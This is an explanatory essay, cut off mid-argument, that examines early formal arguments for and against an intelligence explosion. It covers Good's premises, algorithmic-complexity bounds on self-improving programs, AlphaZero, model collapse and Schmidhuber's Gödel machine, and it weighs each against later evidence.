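# How early formal arguments about an intelligence explosion held up against later evidence

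## What the early arguments set out to prove

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build still better ones, faster and faster, until machines are far more capable than people. From the 1960s until about 2014, a fairly small group of mathematicians, computer scientists, economists and philosophers tried to settle by formal argument whether such a process is inevitable or impossible. They had no such systems to observe, so they reasoned from definitions, theorems and growth equations. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and many of the old assumptions can now be checked.

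### Von Neumann's threshold and Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the phrase. In a lecture at the University of Illinois in December 1949 (the date comes from the references in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*), the mathematician John von Neumann contrasted machines with living things. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete description of that machine, plus rules for assembling it. This suggests that complexity must decrease at every step. But living things copy themselves, and their descendants have become far more complex over evolutionary time.

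Von Neumann proposed that automata with fewer than some minimum number of parts can only build automata simpler than themselves. Above that minimum, they can build others as complex as themselves or more so, and the process can become, in his word, "explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions for machines made from a dozen or two kinds of simple part.

Von Neumann knew this was a conjecture. He had no proper measure of complexity and warned that the claim would stay vague until somebody found one. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) revive the threshold as a hypothesis about language models and point out that von Neumann described what he meant by complexity without defining it. He meant "the potentiality to do things" rather than how intricate an object is, but he fell back on counting parts, which is a crude measure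 of intricacy.

The statistician Irving John Good dropped complexity and talked about intelligence instead. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The passage is three sentences long and leaves out a good deal. With the gaps filled, partly along the lines of the reconstruction that the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, offers, it goes like this:

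1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine. (Good expected one by 2000.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is a better designer than any person.
3. People designed the machine, so a better designer than people can design something better than it.
4. The same goes for its successor and for every machine after that, and each machine does in fact build the next.
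5. The steps are big enough, and come fast enough, to carry the series far beyond human ability.

From these it follows that there will be an intelligence explosion.

Premises 4 and 5 do not appear in Good's three sentences, yet the argument depends mostly on them. Premise 3 is also not fully secure, because a designer can beat people by working faster or more cheaply without producing better designs. Premise 4 needs a general rule that a more intelligent machine is always a better designer of machines, since people did not design the successor and the reasoning in premise 3 no longer covers it. Premise 5 is needed because each machine could design a better one and the series could still make little progress overall. If every machine improves on its predecessor by half as much as its predecessor improved on the one before, the machines get better forever, but the total gain never exceeds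 twice the first step.

### Four claims under one name

The mechanism in Good's argument is now called *recursive self-improvement*, a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at that work. Humans may still do part of the work. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement that speeds up and carries capability far beyond the human level. Recursive self-improvement can therefore happen without an explosion if the gains dwindle.

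Some authors use the term more strictly. In his 2015 survey *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy requires that the system get "better at getting better" and adds that a true case would, in theory, escape diminishing returns. This definition assumes much of the conclusion.

Writers on both sides often conflated four claims that need separate support: that improvement is possible, that it compounds, that it accelerates, and that it has no limit.

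Possibility is the modest one. It requires only that some AI system can produce a system more capable than itself.

Compounding means that each gain makes further gains easier to get. Yampolskiy describes a case of self-improvement that doesn't compound, in which a program that makes other programs run faster optimizes its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. These numbers are illustrative.

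Whether growth accelerates depends on how one measures it. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), a philosopher's critique, distinguishes absolute growth, the units gained per year, from relative growth, the percentage gained per year. If a quantity goes from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4 in equal times, its absolute growth accelerates while its relative growth stays constant. Exponential growth therefore accelerates only in the absolute sense, and it can be very slow. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years at 2% a year. Even with a doubling every two years, it takes twenty. Most accounts of an intelligence explosion call for *super-exponential growth*, which eventually overtakes every exponential curve.

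The weaker version of the claim that capability has no bound is that it could eventually pass every finite level. The stronger version, *singular growth*, is that it could do so before some finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies a class of growth rates that are faster than exponential but not singular, because they never reach a vertical asymptote. Singular growth also requires the *generation time*, the time between one AI system and the next one it helps produce, to fall rapidly towards zero.

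Real physics presumably forbids that, as Chalmers grants. He also thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits, so the limit on intelligence may be far above the human level. A sceptical argument that self-improvement must stop somewhere therefore does not refute the weaker claim that machines will far surpass people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the most prolific writer on the subject in those years, distinguished a core claim from a strong claim in a 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute. The core claim is that improvements compound, because a smarter mind has more intelligence to apply to making itself smarter. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction gone critical, and that the process produces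 superintelligence before it reaches physical limits.

As in fission, growth is exponential if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement on average and every round takes the same time. It is faster than exponential only if that average rises or the rounds get shorter. Yudkowsky expected shorter rounds because progress would move at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, but that is an extra assumption about how long each round takes.

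Six families of formal argument grew up around these claims, and they bear on different ones.

| Family of argument | Claim at issue | What its authors tried to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic information | Possibility | No program can write a program much more complex than itself |
| Provable self-modification | Possibility | A program can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change helps |
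| Computational complexity | Acceleration, and whether there is a bound | Some problems are so hard that extra intelligence buys little |
| Philosophical deduction | Compounding | Repeated steps lead from human-level AI to something far beyond it |
| Growth equations | Acceleration, and the absence of a bound | Capability passes every finite level by a finite date |
| Economic models | Compounding and acceleration | Research output does, or does not, outrun the rising difficulty of finding new ideas |

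Chalmers's argument is the best-known philosophical deduction, and the growth equations start with a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Hardly any of this work covers all four claims. For example, a theorem that proves or disproves possibility does not address acceleration.

### Who was arguing, and with whom

Very little of this discussion took place in machine learning departments. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that Good's article had been "largely unappreciated at the time" and that the later discussion had mostly happened outside academia. People argued on mailing lists and internet forums, in popular books, and at workshops that the Singularity Institute organised.

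Sandberg (2009) wrote *An overview of models of technological singularity* for researchers who wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full breadth of human ability. He reviewed models ranging from conceptual sketches to detailed models of economic growth, and concluded that in then-current models even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

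The fullest academic collection, *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2013), came near the end of the period and included both advocates and critics. Springer published it with a 2012 copyright date. The contents list that co-editor Eric Steinhart posted, under the title *The Singularity Hypothesis*, has twenty chapters, seventeen of them with at least one reply from another author. One part of the book is on scepticism. The economist Robin Hanson replies to two of the chapters on superintelligence, and Yudkowsky replies to a chapter that predicts a slowdown.

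That part on scepticism opens with a contribution on one of the few occasions when mainstream AI researchers considered the question as a group. In February 2009, a panel of leading researchers convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, met at Asilomar in California. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the interim report by the panel's chairs, records "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The group suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The report gives no argument for this low estimate, though, and some panellists reasonably thought that "intelligence explosion" needed a better definition.

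In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist to people in the field. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. That shift and the publication of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 make a natural end to the early period.

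Some participants recall that the opponents of the time also shaped the arguments. *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, a 2022 essay by Soares and Bensinger, defends the institute's old emphasis on the subject. Soares, who entered the field in 2013–2014, recalls many people saying that AGI was impossible, or that it could never exceed humans by much. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected Moore's law to continue unchanged even once AI was doing AI research. Hanson held that human power lies in culture, so no superintelligence could outstrip the rest of humanity. The essay argues that, against such views, the point of talking about recursive self-improvement was to show that a sufficiently smart AI would far surpass people, and that predicting the exact route mattered less.

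A commenter under the essay disputes this, writing that the Singularity Institute intended to build a "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself, and had said so on its website around 2006. In the essay, Soares partly concedes the point by acknowledging that seed AI was one of Yudkowsky's top guesses before deep learning took off. Soares wasn't there for the earlier years and admits to feeling defensive, so his recollection deserves somewhat less weight. Still, the two accounts are compatible, and the essay helps explain why the four claims blurred, since an argument can rebut someone who says "impossible" while staying vague about speed.

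### One program rewriting itself

Many of these authors pictured a seed AI, a single program small and clean enough to understand its own source code, which rewrites that code and so becomes better at rewriting it. Yampolskiy suggested reading RSI (recursive self-improvement) as "Recursive Source-code Improvement", because after a few generations little of the original code would remain and it would be hard to say what the "self" was. In 2015 he knew of no working example. He also considered a mixed case, in which human scientists build better AI using better software tools, but doubted that it counted as self-improvement because the scientists stay the same.

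Good, by contrast, expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and his article is largely a theory of how the brain represents meaning. The source-code picture made sense later, when neural networks were out of favour. According to Soares and Bensinger, nothing in AI worked very well in 2003, so it was reasonable to guess that progress would have to wait for a real understanding of intelligence. Anyone who had that understanding could write it down as a compact program.

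Companies now build AI systems differently. A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody writes by hand. A relatively short training program adjusts the weights gradually until the network predicts a huge body of text well, and further training rewards it for good answers and completed tasks. The main training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Before it starts, researchers run many smaller experiments to find out which data, network designs and training settings work. The computing power for these experiments is called *research compute*. Building a better model usually takes new data, more computing power and another run, and researchers rarely do it by editing the old model. In his slides, Selman credits the success of deep learning to ideas from the mid-1980s plus several orders of magnitude more computing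 power and data, and adds that the advance "was not anticipated". Some systems do edit themselves, but the code they rewrite is mostly the scaffolding around a model. Zhang and colleagues say that even the most sophisticated of these systems still depend on outside benchmarks and on criteria that people designed.

The system that improves today looks more like an organisation with its staff, chips and models than a program working alone on its own source code. This doesn't refute the early arguments, because Good's premises don't mention source code, and an organisation whose AI systems do more and more of its research fits the definition of recursive self-improvement. But a theorem about programs that edit themselves may be correct and still not apply to such an organisation.

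A formal argument about an intelligence explosion can fail in three ways. The theorem may not follow from its premises. The premises may not describe any system that anyone builds or is likely to build. Or the theorem may hold for real systems but concern the wrong quantity, such as the length of a program when the dispute is about what the program can do. An argument with the first fault is wrong, while one with either of the others can be mathematically correct and still leave the question open. Some arguments have none of these faults but remain unsettled because they depend on a number that nobody had measured for AI research at the time, such as how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

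## Can a program write a more complex program than itself?

Von Neumann's conjecture about machines that build machines lacked a proper measure of complexity, which mathematicians found in the 1960s. In 2008 Matt Mahoney, a programmer who specialises in data compression, used that measure to argue that a program which improves itself without outside help can gain almost nothing. The mathematics is sound, apart from an overstatement in the first version. But the argument counts against self-improving AI only if such a system takes in no information from outside and a more capable program has to be more complex.

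### Complexity as program length

The *algorithmic complexity* of an object, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of 01 repeated half a million times has a complexity of perhaps a couple of hundred bits, because a one-line program prints it. A million tosses of a fair coin, written as binary digits, almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the string itself will print it. The first million binary digits of π look as patternless as the coin tosses, but a short program computes them, so their complexity is low.

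The exact number depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, because one can always add a translator of fixed length.

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) points out that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, is far from the everyday meaning of "complexity". If the laws of physics fit into 500 bits (a figure for illustration), so does the whole history of the universe, since a program containing the laws could compute all of it, given enough time and memory. The Earth alone is far more complex, because a program that prints only the Earth must also specify where in the universe to find it. The most complex strings of any given length are random noise.

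### A bound on programs that take no input

Mahoney raised the question on SL4, a mailing list about the technological singularity. In June 2008 Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement, even a simple simulation. He ruled out evolution by random change and an external fitness test, and he ruled out agents that receive information from outside on how to improve. Among the arguments against self-improvement he listed this one: "A Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity." (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer running a program.)

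Taken literally, the claim that no program can write a more complex program than itself is false. Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample in the same thread, and McCabe's *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008) quotes and answers it. In his example, a program prints a copy of itself with a model number one higher than its own, and each copy does the same. The line of descendants never ends, and no two of them are alike. But only finitely many programs are as simple as the first one or simpler, because only finitely many short programs can print them. So some descendant must be more complex than the first program. The parent of the earliest such descendant is no more complex than the first program, so it has printed something more complex than itself.

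Mahoney gives a more careful version in *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs*, which he circulated as a draft in September 2008 and which is dated 2010. Yampolskiy summarises it in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. A goal is a function that gives every possible output a score. A program has that goal if its score never falls as it gets more running time, and always eventually rises further. Roughly, one program improves on another if both have the same goal and the first gets a higher score in the same time. Each program prints its successor when given the input −1. If every successor improves on its parent, the first program in the sequence counts as recursively self-improving.

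Nothing enters this process from outside, so the first program and the number n fix the nth program completely. To print it, one needs only the first program, the number n, and a short loop that asks each program for its successor until it reaches the nth. With K for algorithmic complexity and c for the length of the loop:

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c

Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, plus some overhead to mark where the number ends. A standard encoding needs at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits in total; Shane Legg (2006) uses it for other purposes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* Apart from the fixed length of the loop, a million rewrites add 20 bits for the number and roughly 10 for the overhead, about as much complexity as four typed characters. A billion rewrites add 41 bits. De Blanc's counterexample fits the bound exactly, because the model number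 is n.

Yampolskiy takes the result to imply that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice. But two days after announcing the draft, Mahoney agreed that its definitions do not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program whose output improves when it has longer to run. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes his message. If so, the bound means little more than that running a program for longer takes hardly any extra code.

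### How complex a good predictor has to be

Mahoney's bound applies to program length, so it limits ability only if greater ability requires a longer program. Two years earlier, Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had proved a result linking ability to length. It covers programs that read a sequence of binary digits and guess the next digit. Such a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and it can use as much time, memory and data as it needs.

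For every predictor there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. A program can generate this sequence by repeatedly running the predictor and writing down the opposite of the digit it predicts. This program consists of the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of roughly n or more. Legg also showed that a complexity only slightly above n is enough.

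Combined with Mahoney's bound, this limits what a program's descendants can learn. Suppose a 10,000-bit program takes no input and rewrites itself a million times. If the fixed constants are small, none of its descendants will be able to learn every sequence of complexity up to 11,000 bits.

The word "every" matters because it includes sequences built to defeat the predictor, and such worst cases may have little to do with the sequences people need to predict. A predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in an endless run of zeros, however complex the beginning. Slightly better programs can learn any string that repeats forever, even if the string is far more complex than they are.

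Legg's powerful predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and keeps those that match the digits so far. Some of these programs stall and never print another digit. To determine when to stop waiting for them, the predictor uses a built-in constant, the number of programs that never stall. That constant takes about n bits, which is most of the predictor's complexity, and no general method can compute it. Even with the constant, nobody could run the predictor for n = 100, because it would have to run about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs at once.

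### More complex does not mean more capable

Yudkowsky was answering an argument of the same form about determining whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this for all others, and a program that could do it for all programs up to a certain size would have to be about that complex itself. Opponents of self-improvement concluded that a system has to take in complexity from outside to improve.

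Yudkowsky replied that this is a non sequitur. Perhaps solving everything up to complexity N requires a complexity of about N, but adding complexity doesn't make a program able to solve more, since random bits add complexity too. He also argued that the limit is an upper bound that programs are unlikely to get near. He said he would be astonished if a machine with 500 internal states could settle the question for all machines with up to 50.

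His main example is a 400-bit program that simulates an entire universe. Life evolves there, develops science and computers, and after a very long time forms a civilisation of superintelligences spanning galaxies. By the mathematical definition, the whole civilisation has a complexity of 400 bits. A single human brain is much more complex, because specifying that particular brain takes far more than 400 bits. It would be odd to conclude from this that the human is better at mathematics than the civilisation.

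The example requires a computer that can simulate a universe, and the claim that 400 bits would be enough is a guess. The example still establishes that low complexity and great ability are compatible in principle, but not whether a small program could become a powerful one with a feasible amount of computation.

Accounting for the computation required also answers a related argument from Mahoney and Yampolskiy. In Mahoney's version, an agent that could reliably produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy argues by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem until it rewrites itself. The rewriting could count as part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. Yudkowsky had already mocked this reasoning with the line "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist."

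The proof uses "can solve" in two senses. If it means "could solve eventually, by any route, including building a successor", then the original program can solve the problem, and the assumption that it can't is false. If it means "can solve in an hour as it now stands", then only the successor can solve the problem, and there is no contradiction. People who care about self-improvement usually mean something like the second sense.

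Algorithmic complexity ignores running time. A program that answers in a second can have the same complexity as one that needs a trillion years. McCabe made a similar point about quantity: a billion PCs can do far more work than one but are hardly more complex, since describing them takes only a short extra instruction to make copies. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a more recent essay, disputes a revival of the argument. A commenter on the essay adds that programs could improve themselves by finding faster programs that draw the same conclusions. Most people would call that self-improvement, and it doesn't require more complexity.

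A closed system, meaning one that takes in no information from outside, cannot find out facts that its starting point leaves open, such as how a coin landed in another room. Yudkowsky accepts this. He writes that looking at the stars tells an observer where in the universe it is, but teaches it little mathematics that it couldn't have worked out with its eyes closed.

### Self-play from short code

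Five days after his first message, Mahoney also proposed an experiment to test his argument. A program would make a randomly modified copy of itself and play chess against it, and the loser would be deleted. He expected the survivor to play very well after many rounds. He saw two flaws: the modified copies might cheat, and progress would stop once the programs had solved chess.

Nine years later DeepMind did something close to this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero started with the rules, a search procedure and a neural network with random weights. It trained only on games against itself, and the network learned to predict who would win and which moves the search would favour. Within 24 hours it beat a champion program in each of the three games. Generating the self-play games took 5,000 specialised chips.

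Mahoney's bound held throughout AlphaZero's training but placed no noticeable limit on its skill. The trained network consists of millions of weights that look like noise, but anyone with the code, the rules, the random seed and the number of training steps could in principle compute them again. Random timing differences among the chips add some bits of complexity, but no skill. AlphaZero is a hopeless beginner after one game and better than any human after tens of millions. Yet the two versions have almost the same algorithmic complexity, because the difference comes down to the few digits that specify how many games to play.

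AlphaZero is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion. People wrote its learning procedure, and it never changed that procedure, so it got better at Go without getting better at learning. It also learned from a game whose rules clearly determine who has won.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (early 2026), Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure for an observer with limited computing time. The observer uses whichever predictive model it can run in that time that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and whatever the model fails to predict. *Epiplexity* is the length of that model. The unpredictable remainder counts as randomness for this observer, even if a slower program could explain it.

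By this measure, a deterministic computation can create information. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator has tiny algorithmic complexity, but an observer with limited time can find no pattern in it, so it counts as nearly all randomness and has almost no epiplexity. Other simple rules produce data with a lot of structure to learn. Finzi and colleagues show that a model trained on such data can contain a more complex program than the one that generated the data. Mahoney's argument seemed to rule this out, but the two results are consistent because his observer has unlimited time. The measure doesn't indicate whether the structure is useful for any particular purpose, and it comes with no theorem that self-improvement will continue.

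The same is true of much machine-learning research. A training run is a computation, so the code, the data and the random seed determine its result. Researchers who already have all three gain no information from running it, by the standard of algorithmic complexity. They run it because they have no way to find out the result with less computation.

### Systems that take in outside data

Language models don't satisfy Mahoney's no-input premise. In 2008, McCabe cited the bound for programs with input, which is that an output's complexity cannot exceed the sum of the program's complexity and the input's complexity, plus a small constant. McCabe thought this made the issue moot because the input to any real device is enormously complex.

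Language models train on trillions of words. If each word contained one bit that the training program could not have predicted, ten trillion words would raise the limit on the resulting program's complexity by ten trillion bits. A million generations without input would raise it by about 30 bits.

Mahoney's original message gives a biological example. Mahoney estimated human genetic information at about 10 million bits and the knowledge a brain can learn at about a billion. On those figures, roughly 99% of an adult's information comes from outside the genome.

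Mahoney deliberately left such cases out. In the September message, he declined to count machine learning, education, evolution or economic development as recursive self-improvement, because they all draw on information that was not available at the start. He did accept books on how to write books, and computer-aided design of faster computers. He wanted to isolate improvement in which the agent itself knows the goal and can test its progress towards it, though he wrote that month that he knew of no working model of that. This is reasonable to study, but Good's argument never required a machine cut off from the world. Companies that build AI collect new data for every generation, so the theorem's main premise is false for their systems, although the theorem itself is correct.

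### Training on a model's own output

The no-input premise could become true again if AI systems run out of human text and have to learn mostly from their own writing. Zenil (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* that such systems must deteriorate.

Zenil models self-training as a loop. In each round, a share α of the training data is fresh data from the world, the rest is output from the current model, and the next model learns to imitate the mixture. If α stays fixed above zero and every model imitates perfectly, the loop converges on the true distribution of the data. The impossibility results apply when α falls to zero, a condition that Zenil argues real autonomy requires.

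When each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare kinds of output disappear and variety shrinks over many rounds. Suppose a model produces a certain kind of sentence once in a thousand samples on average, and its successor learns from a thousand samples. There is about a 37% chance that none of them contains such a sentence, in which case a successor that only imitates its samples will never produce one. Each round also adds a small random error to the model's average behaviour. Fresh data would pull the average back towards the truth, but without it the errors add up like the steps of a random walk.

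Earlier experiments had found similar behaviour. Zenil recounts that when researchers trained models on earlier models' output, diversity dropped quickly and the rarest cases disappeared first. The researchers named this *model collapse*. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets it as a fall in the entropy and algorithmic complexity of the training data, and argues that it would affect even a system that understood itself perfectly. Lost complexity does matter here, because the data lose information about the world, and no amount of computation can recover a fact that the data no longer contain.

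But the conclusion depends on how the loop works. The random-walk result holds only if the errors stay about the same size. If the samples grew enough that each new error had half the variance of the last, the total variance would never exceed twice that of the first error. The loop also discards old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that models collapsed when each generation's output replaced the original data, but not when it was added to them. When output is added, the share of real data still shrinks towards zero, but all the real data stay in the training set.

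The most important assumption is that the next model learns from everything the last one wrote. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten. If a checker discards the wrong answers and the next model trains on the rest, every answer it learns from is right. Zenil recognises this exception. He says AlphaZero could improve without outside data because the rules of the game determine exactly who won, and he limits the impossibility results to systems whose ground truth is not "strictly encoded in a formal, executable environment". The results therefore exclude much of programming and all of machine-checked mathematics.

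Information theory alone doesn't establish Zenil's further claim that imperfect checkers lead to collapse. A checker that answers yes-or-no questions correctly nine times in ten, with random errors, still supplies about half a bit of information per question when both answers are equally likely. The problem arises when errors are systematic and the model learns to exploit them, which depends on the quality of the evaluator.

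The first version of the paper claimed that generative models cannot produce truly novel concepts, but the revised version explicitly does not claim this. The revision also reports an experiment with 48 hidden rules, drawn from a set of 11,250, that each generate a string of binary digits. A program received the first eight digits and then went through 14 rounds of updating.

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on later digits | Exact rule found |
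|---|---|---|
| The program's own current guess | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true digit at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true digit at the position the program was least sure of | 100% | 100% |

In all three conditions the program stayed perfectly consistent with the evidence it had accepted, so consistency didn't indicate whether it was improving. The result is clear but unsurprising, since picking one rule out of 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits if all are equally likely, and the checker supplied 14 true digits. The experiment confirms that guessing can't give a system facts it has no access to.

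In another of Zenil's experiments, the data stayed fixed at 16 digits and only the size of the search changed. Methods that searched a growing set of candidate rules got better at predicting the next 64 digits, and the best averaged 74.8% accuracy. A small neural network trained on the same 16 digits stayed at 54.4%, close to chance. Although the search methods had the advantage of being given a class of rules that contained the right one, they improved through computation alone.

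### What a closed system can still learn

Some language-model systems now come fairly close to AlphaZero's method. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a "zero-data" form of self-play in which a model starts from only a base model, sets its own tasks and learns by solving them. In one such system, Absolute Zero (2025), a model wrote short programs, then had to predict their output, find an input that gave a certain output, or reconstruct a program from examples of what it did. A Python interpreter checked the answers. Absolute Zero outperformed comparable models in coding and mathematics, even though those models had trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples.

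"Zero-data" is a slightly misleading name, because the base model was already trained on a large part of the internet. These systems show that, without new human examples, a model can get better at using what it has already learned, but not that it could have started from nothing, as AlphaZero did. Across the wider literature, Chen and colleagues find that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't.

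In a 2024 position paper, *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind considers a closed system with a learning agent inside it and an observer outside, who judges the agent's performance but passes nothing in. He argues that the agent can master any ability the observer cares about if its feedback is informative and agrees with the observer's judgement, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity and computing resources.

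Schaul offers an argument for this, not a proof, and reports no experiments. He assumes that resources will keep growing, so he focuses on the other two conditions, feedback and coverage. An agent that learns from its own language can drift into a narrow range of topics, so Schaul proposes that it play many different language games, each with its own scoring method. AlphaZero met all three conditions, since the rules determined the result of every game and self-play kept producing new positions. An AI system that does research would also need a score for its ideas, and running code in an interpreter can't determine whether an idea was worth pursuing.

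## Self-improvement by proof and by testing

A program that keeps changing itself needs a way to tell better versions from worse ones, called an *evaluator*. The evaluator can be a proof, a test suite, a benchmark, a learned judge or a person. In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber chose the strictest of these, proof, and designed a program that may change itself only after proving that the change is worth making. Old results in logic limit what such a program can do. Sceptics also said that no learning program, with or without proofs, had ever kept improving for long. The self-improving systems of 2025 and 2026 use tests instead of proofs.

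### How the Gödel machine works

Schmidhuber called his design the *Gödel machine*, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed a mathematical formula that refers to itself. Schmidhuber's *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* describes it as a program with two parts. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and the other searches for proofs. The program can rewrite both parts.

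Its goal is a formula called the utility function. In the standard version, this is the total reward r that the machine can expect to collect from the present time t until the end of its life at time T:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

The machine also needs axioms, which its designers write into the initial program. There are six groups:

- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory
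- which events bring rewards, and what computing and acting cost
- what the machine may assume about how its environment reacts
- the usual rules of arithmetic, probability and text handling
- the initial contents of memory, including the program's own code
- the utility function

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, since some programs print their own source code.

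The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what the machine's memory currently contains. Every line therefore follows from the axioms and from observed facts.
2. A proof-writing program can also write a candidate replacement for the machine's code.
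3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof is a *target theorem*, which states that switching to the replacement now has higher utility than carrying on with the search.
4. If it is, the machine hands control to the replacement, which may overwrite any of the software, including the searcher and the axioms. Otherwise the search continues.

The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, without calculating either. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, gives the example of an agent with an empty fridge at 8:00 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. The agent can prove, without working out the best route, that setting off now is better than staying at home. The machine may even change its utility function, but only if the change is an improvement as measured by the current function, so a new function that gave enormous rewards for nothing would not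 qualify.

### What the optimality theorem covers

Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the Gödel machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making it now has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another one. The short proof relies on the fact that carrying on with the search includes every rewrite the searcher would find later, so a rewrite that beats carrying on also beats waiting for any of those. The Gödel machine thus compares each rewrite with everything it could otherwise go on to do, unlike a method that accepts every small improvement and can get stuck at a local optimum.

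The Gödel machine's guarantee holds only relative to the axioms and the searcher that the machine starts with. It doesn't imply that the machine will ever find a proof, so a machine that never changes still satisfies the theorem. The theorem also doesn't quantify the size of an improvement or imply that one improvement leads to the next. It supports the claim that self-improvement is possible in principle, but not that it compounds or accelerates.

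The biggest practical omission is the time needed to find a proof. The initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the time that falls exponentially with the program's length. With K possible instructions, a program of length l gets 1/Kˡ of the time. If some program could write the required proof in f steps, the search takes on the order of f × Kˡ steps. Schmidhuber calls this an optimal order of complexity, because Kˡ is a constant that doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task. But the constant can be too large for the search to finish in practice. If there are ten possible instructions, and the right program is thirty instructions long and needs a thousand steps, the search takes about 10³³ steps. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need some 32 million years. The machine could switch to a faster searcher, but only after the slow one had found a proof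 that justified the change.

Axioms can also be consistent but false. If the axioms about the environment are wrong, the machine can correctly deduce that a disastrous rewrite is a good idea. Schmidhuber allows for uncertainty by adding the rules of probability, and thinks that a machine with probabilistic hardware may be the most realistic version, but the probabilities still depend on assumptions that someone has to write down. Nobody knows how to write axioms that would let a machine prove that a new mixture of training data will make a language model better at research.

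### Undecidability and the trouble with trusting a successor

Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine has to ignore improvements whose benefit it can't prove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic and simple enough for a program to list leaves some true statements unprovable. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Zhang and colleagues prove a version for self-improvement, showing that no general procedure can decide whether a rewrite is an improvement. They also construct a program that simulates its own code before modifying it, and prove that it makes the same rewrites as the Gödel machine, so the optimality guarantee carries over.

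These results rule out only a procedure that gets every case right. A machine can still make progress by accepting the changes it can prove and leaving the rest alone. Schmidhuber also pointed out that Rice's theorem concerns behaviour over infinitely many inputs, while a real machine handles a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. He was not worried about the improvements such a machine would miss, because where there is no proof, "humans cannot do much either". That remark has not held up, since engineers improve software every day without proving anything about it.

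A more specific difficulty comes from Löb's 1955 theorem. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 as the *Löbian obstacle*. They were studying agents that build successors similar to or slightly better than themselves, which in turn build others. *Tiling agents*, an entry on the internet forum LessWrong, calls this an agent "tiling itself". The first agent tries to make sure that its descendants will keep pursuing its goals.

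Say that the agent uses a proof system T and takes an action only when T proves that the action serves its goal. It is thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because a cleverer successor will think of things that the agent hasn't. So it has to reason in general terms:

1. The successor will act only when T proves that the action serves the goal.
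2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So the successor's actions will serve the goal.

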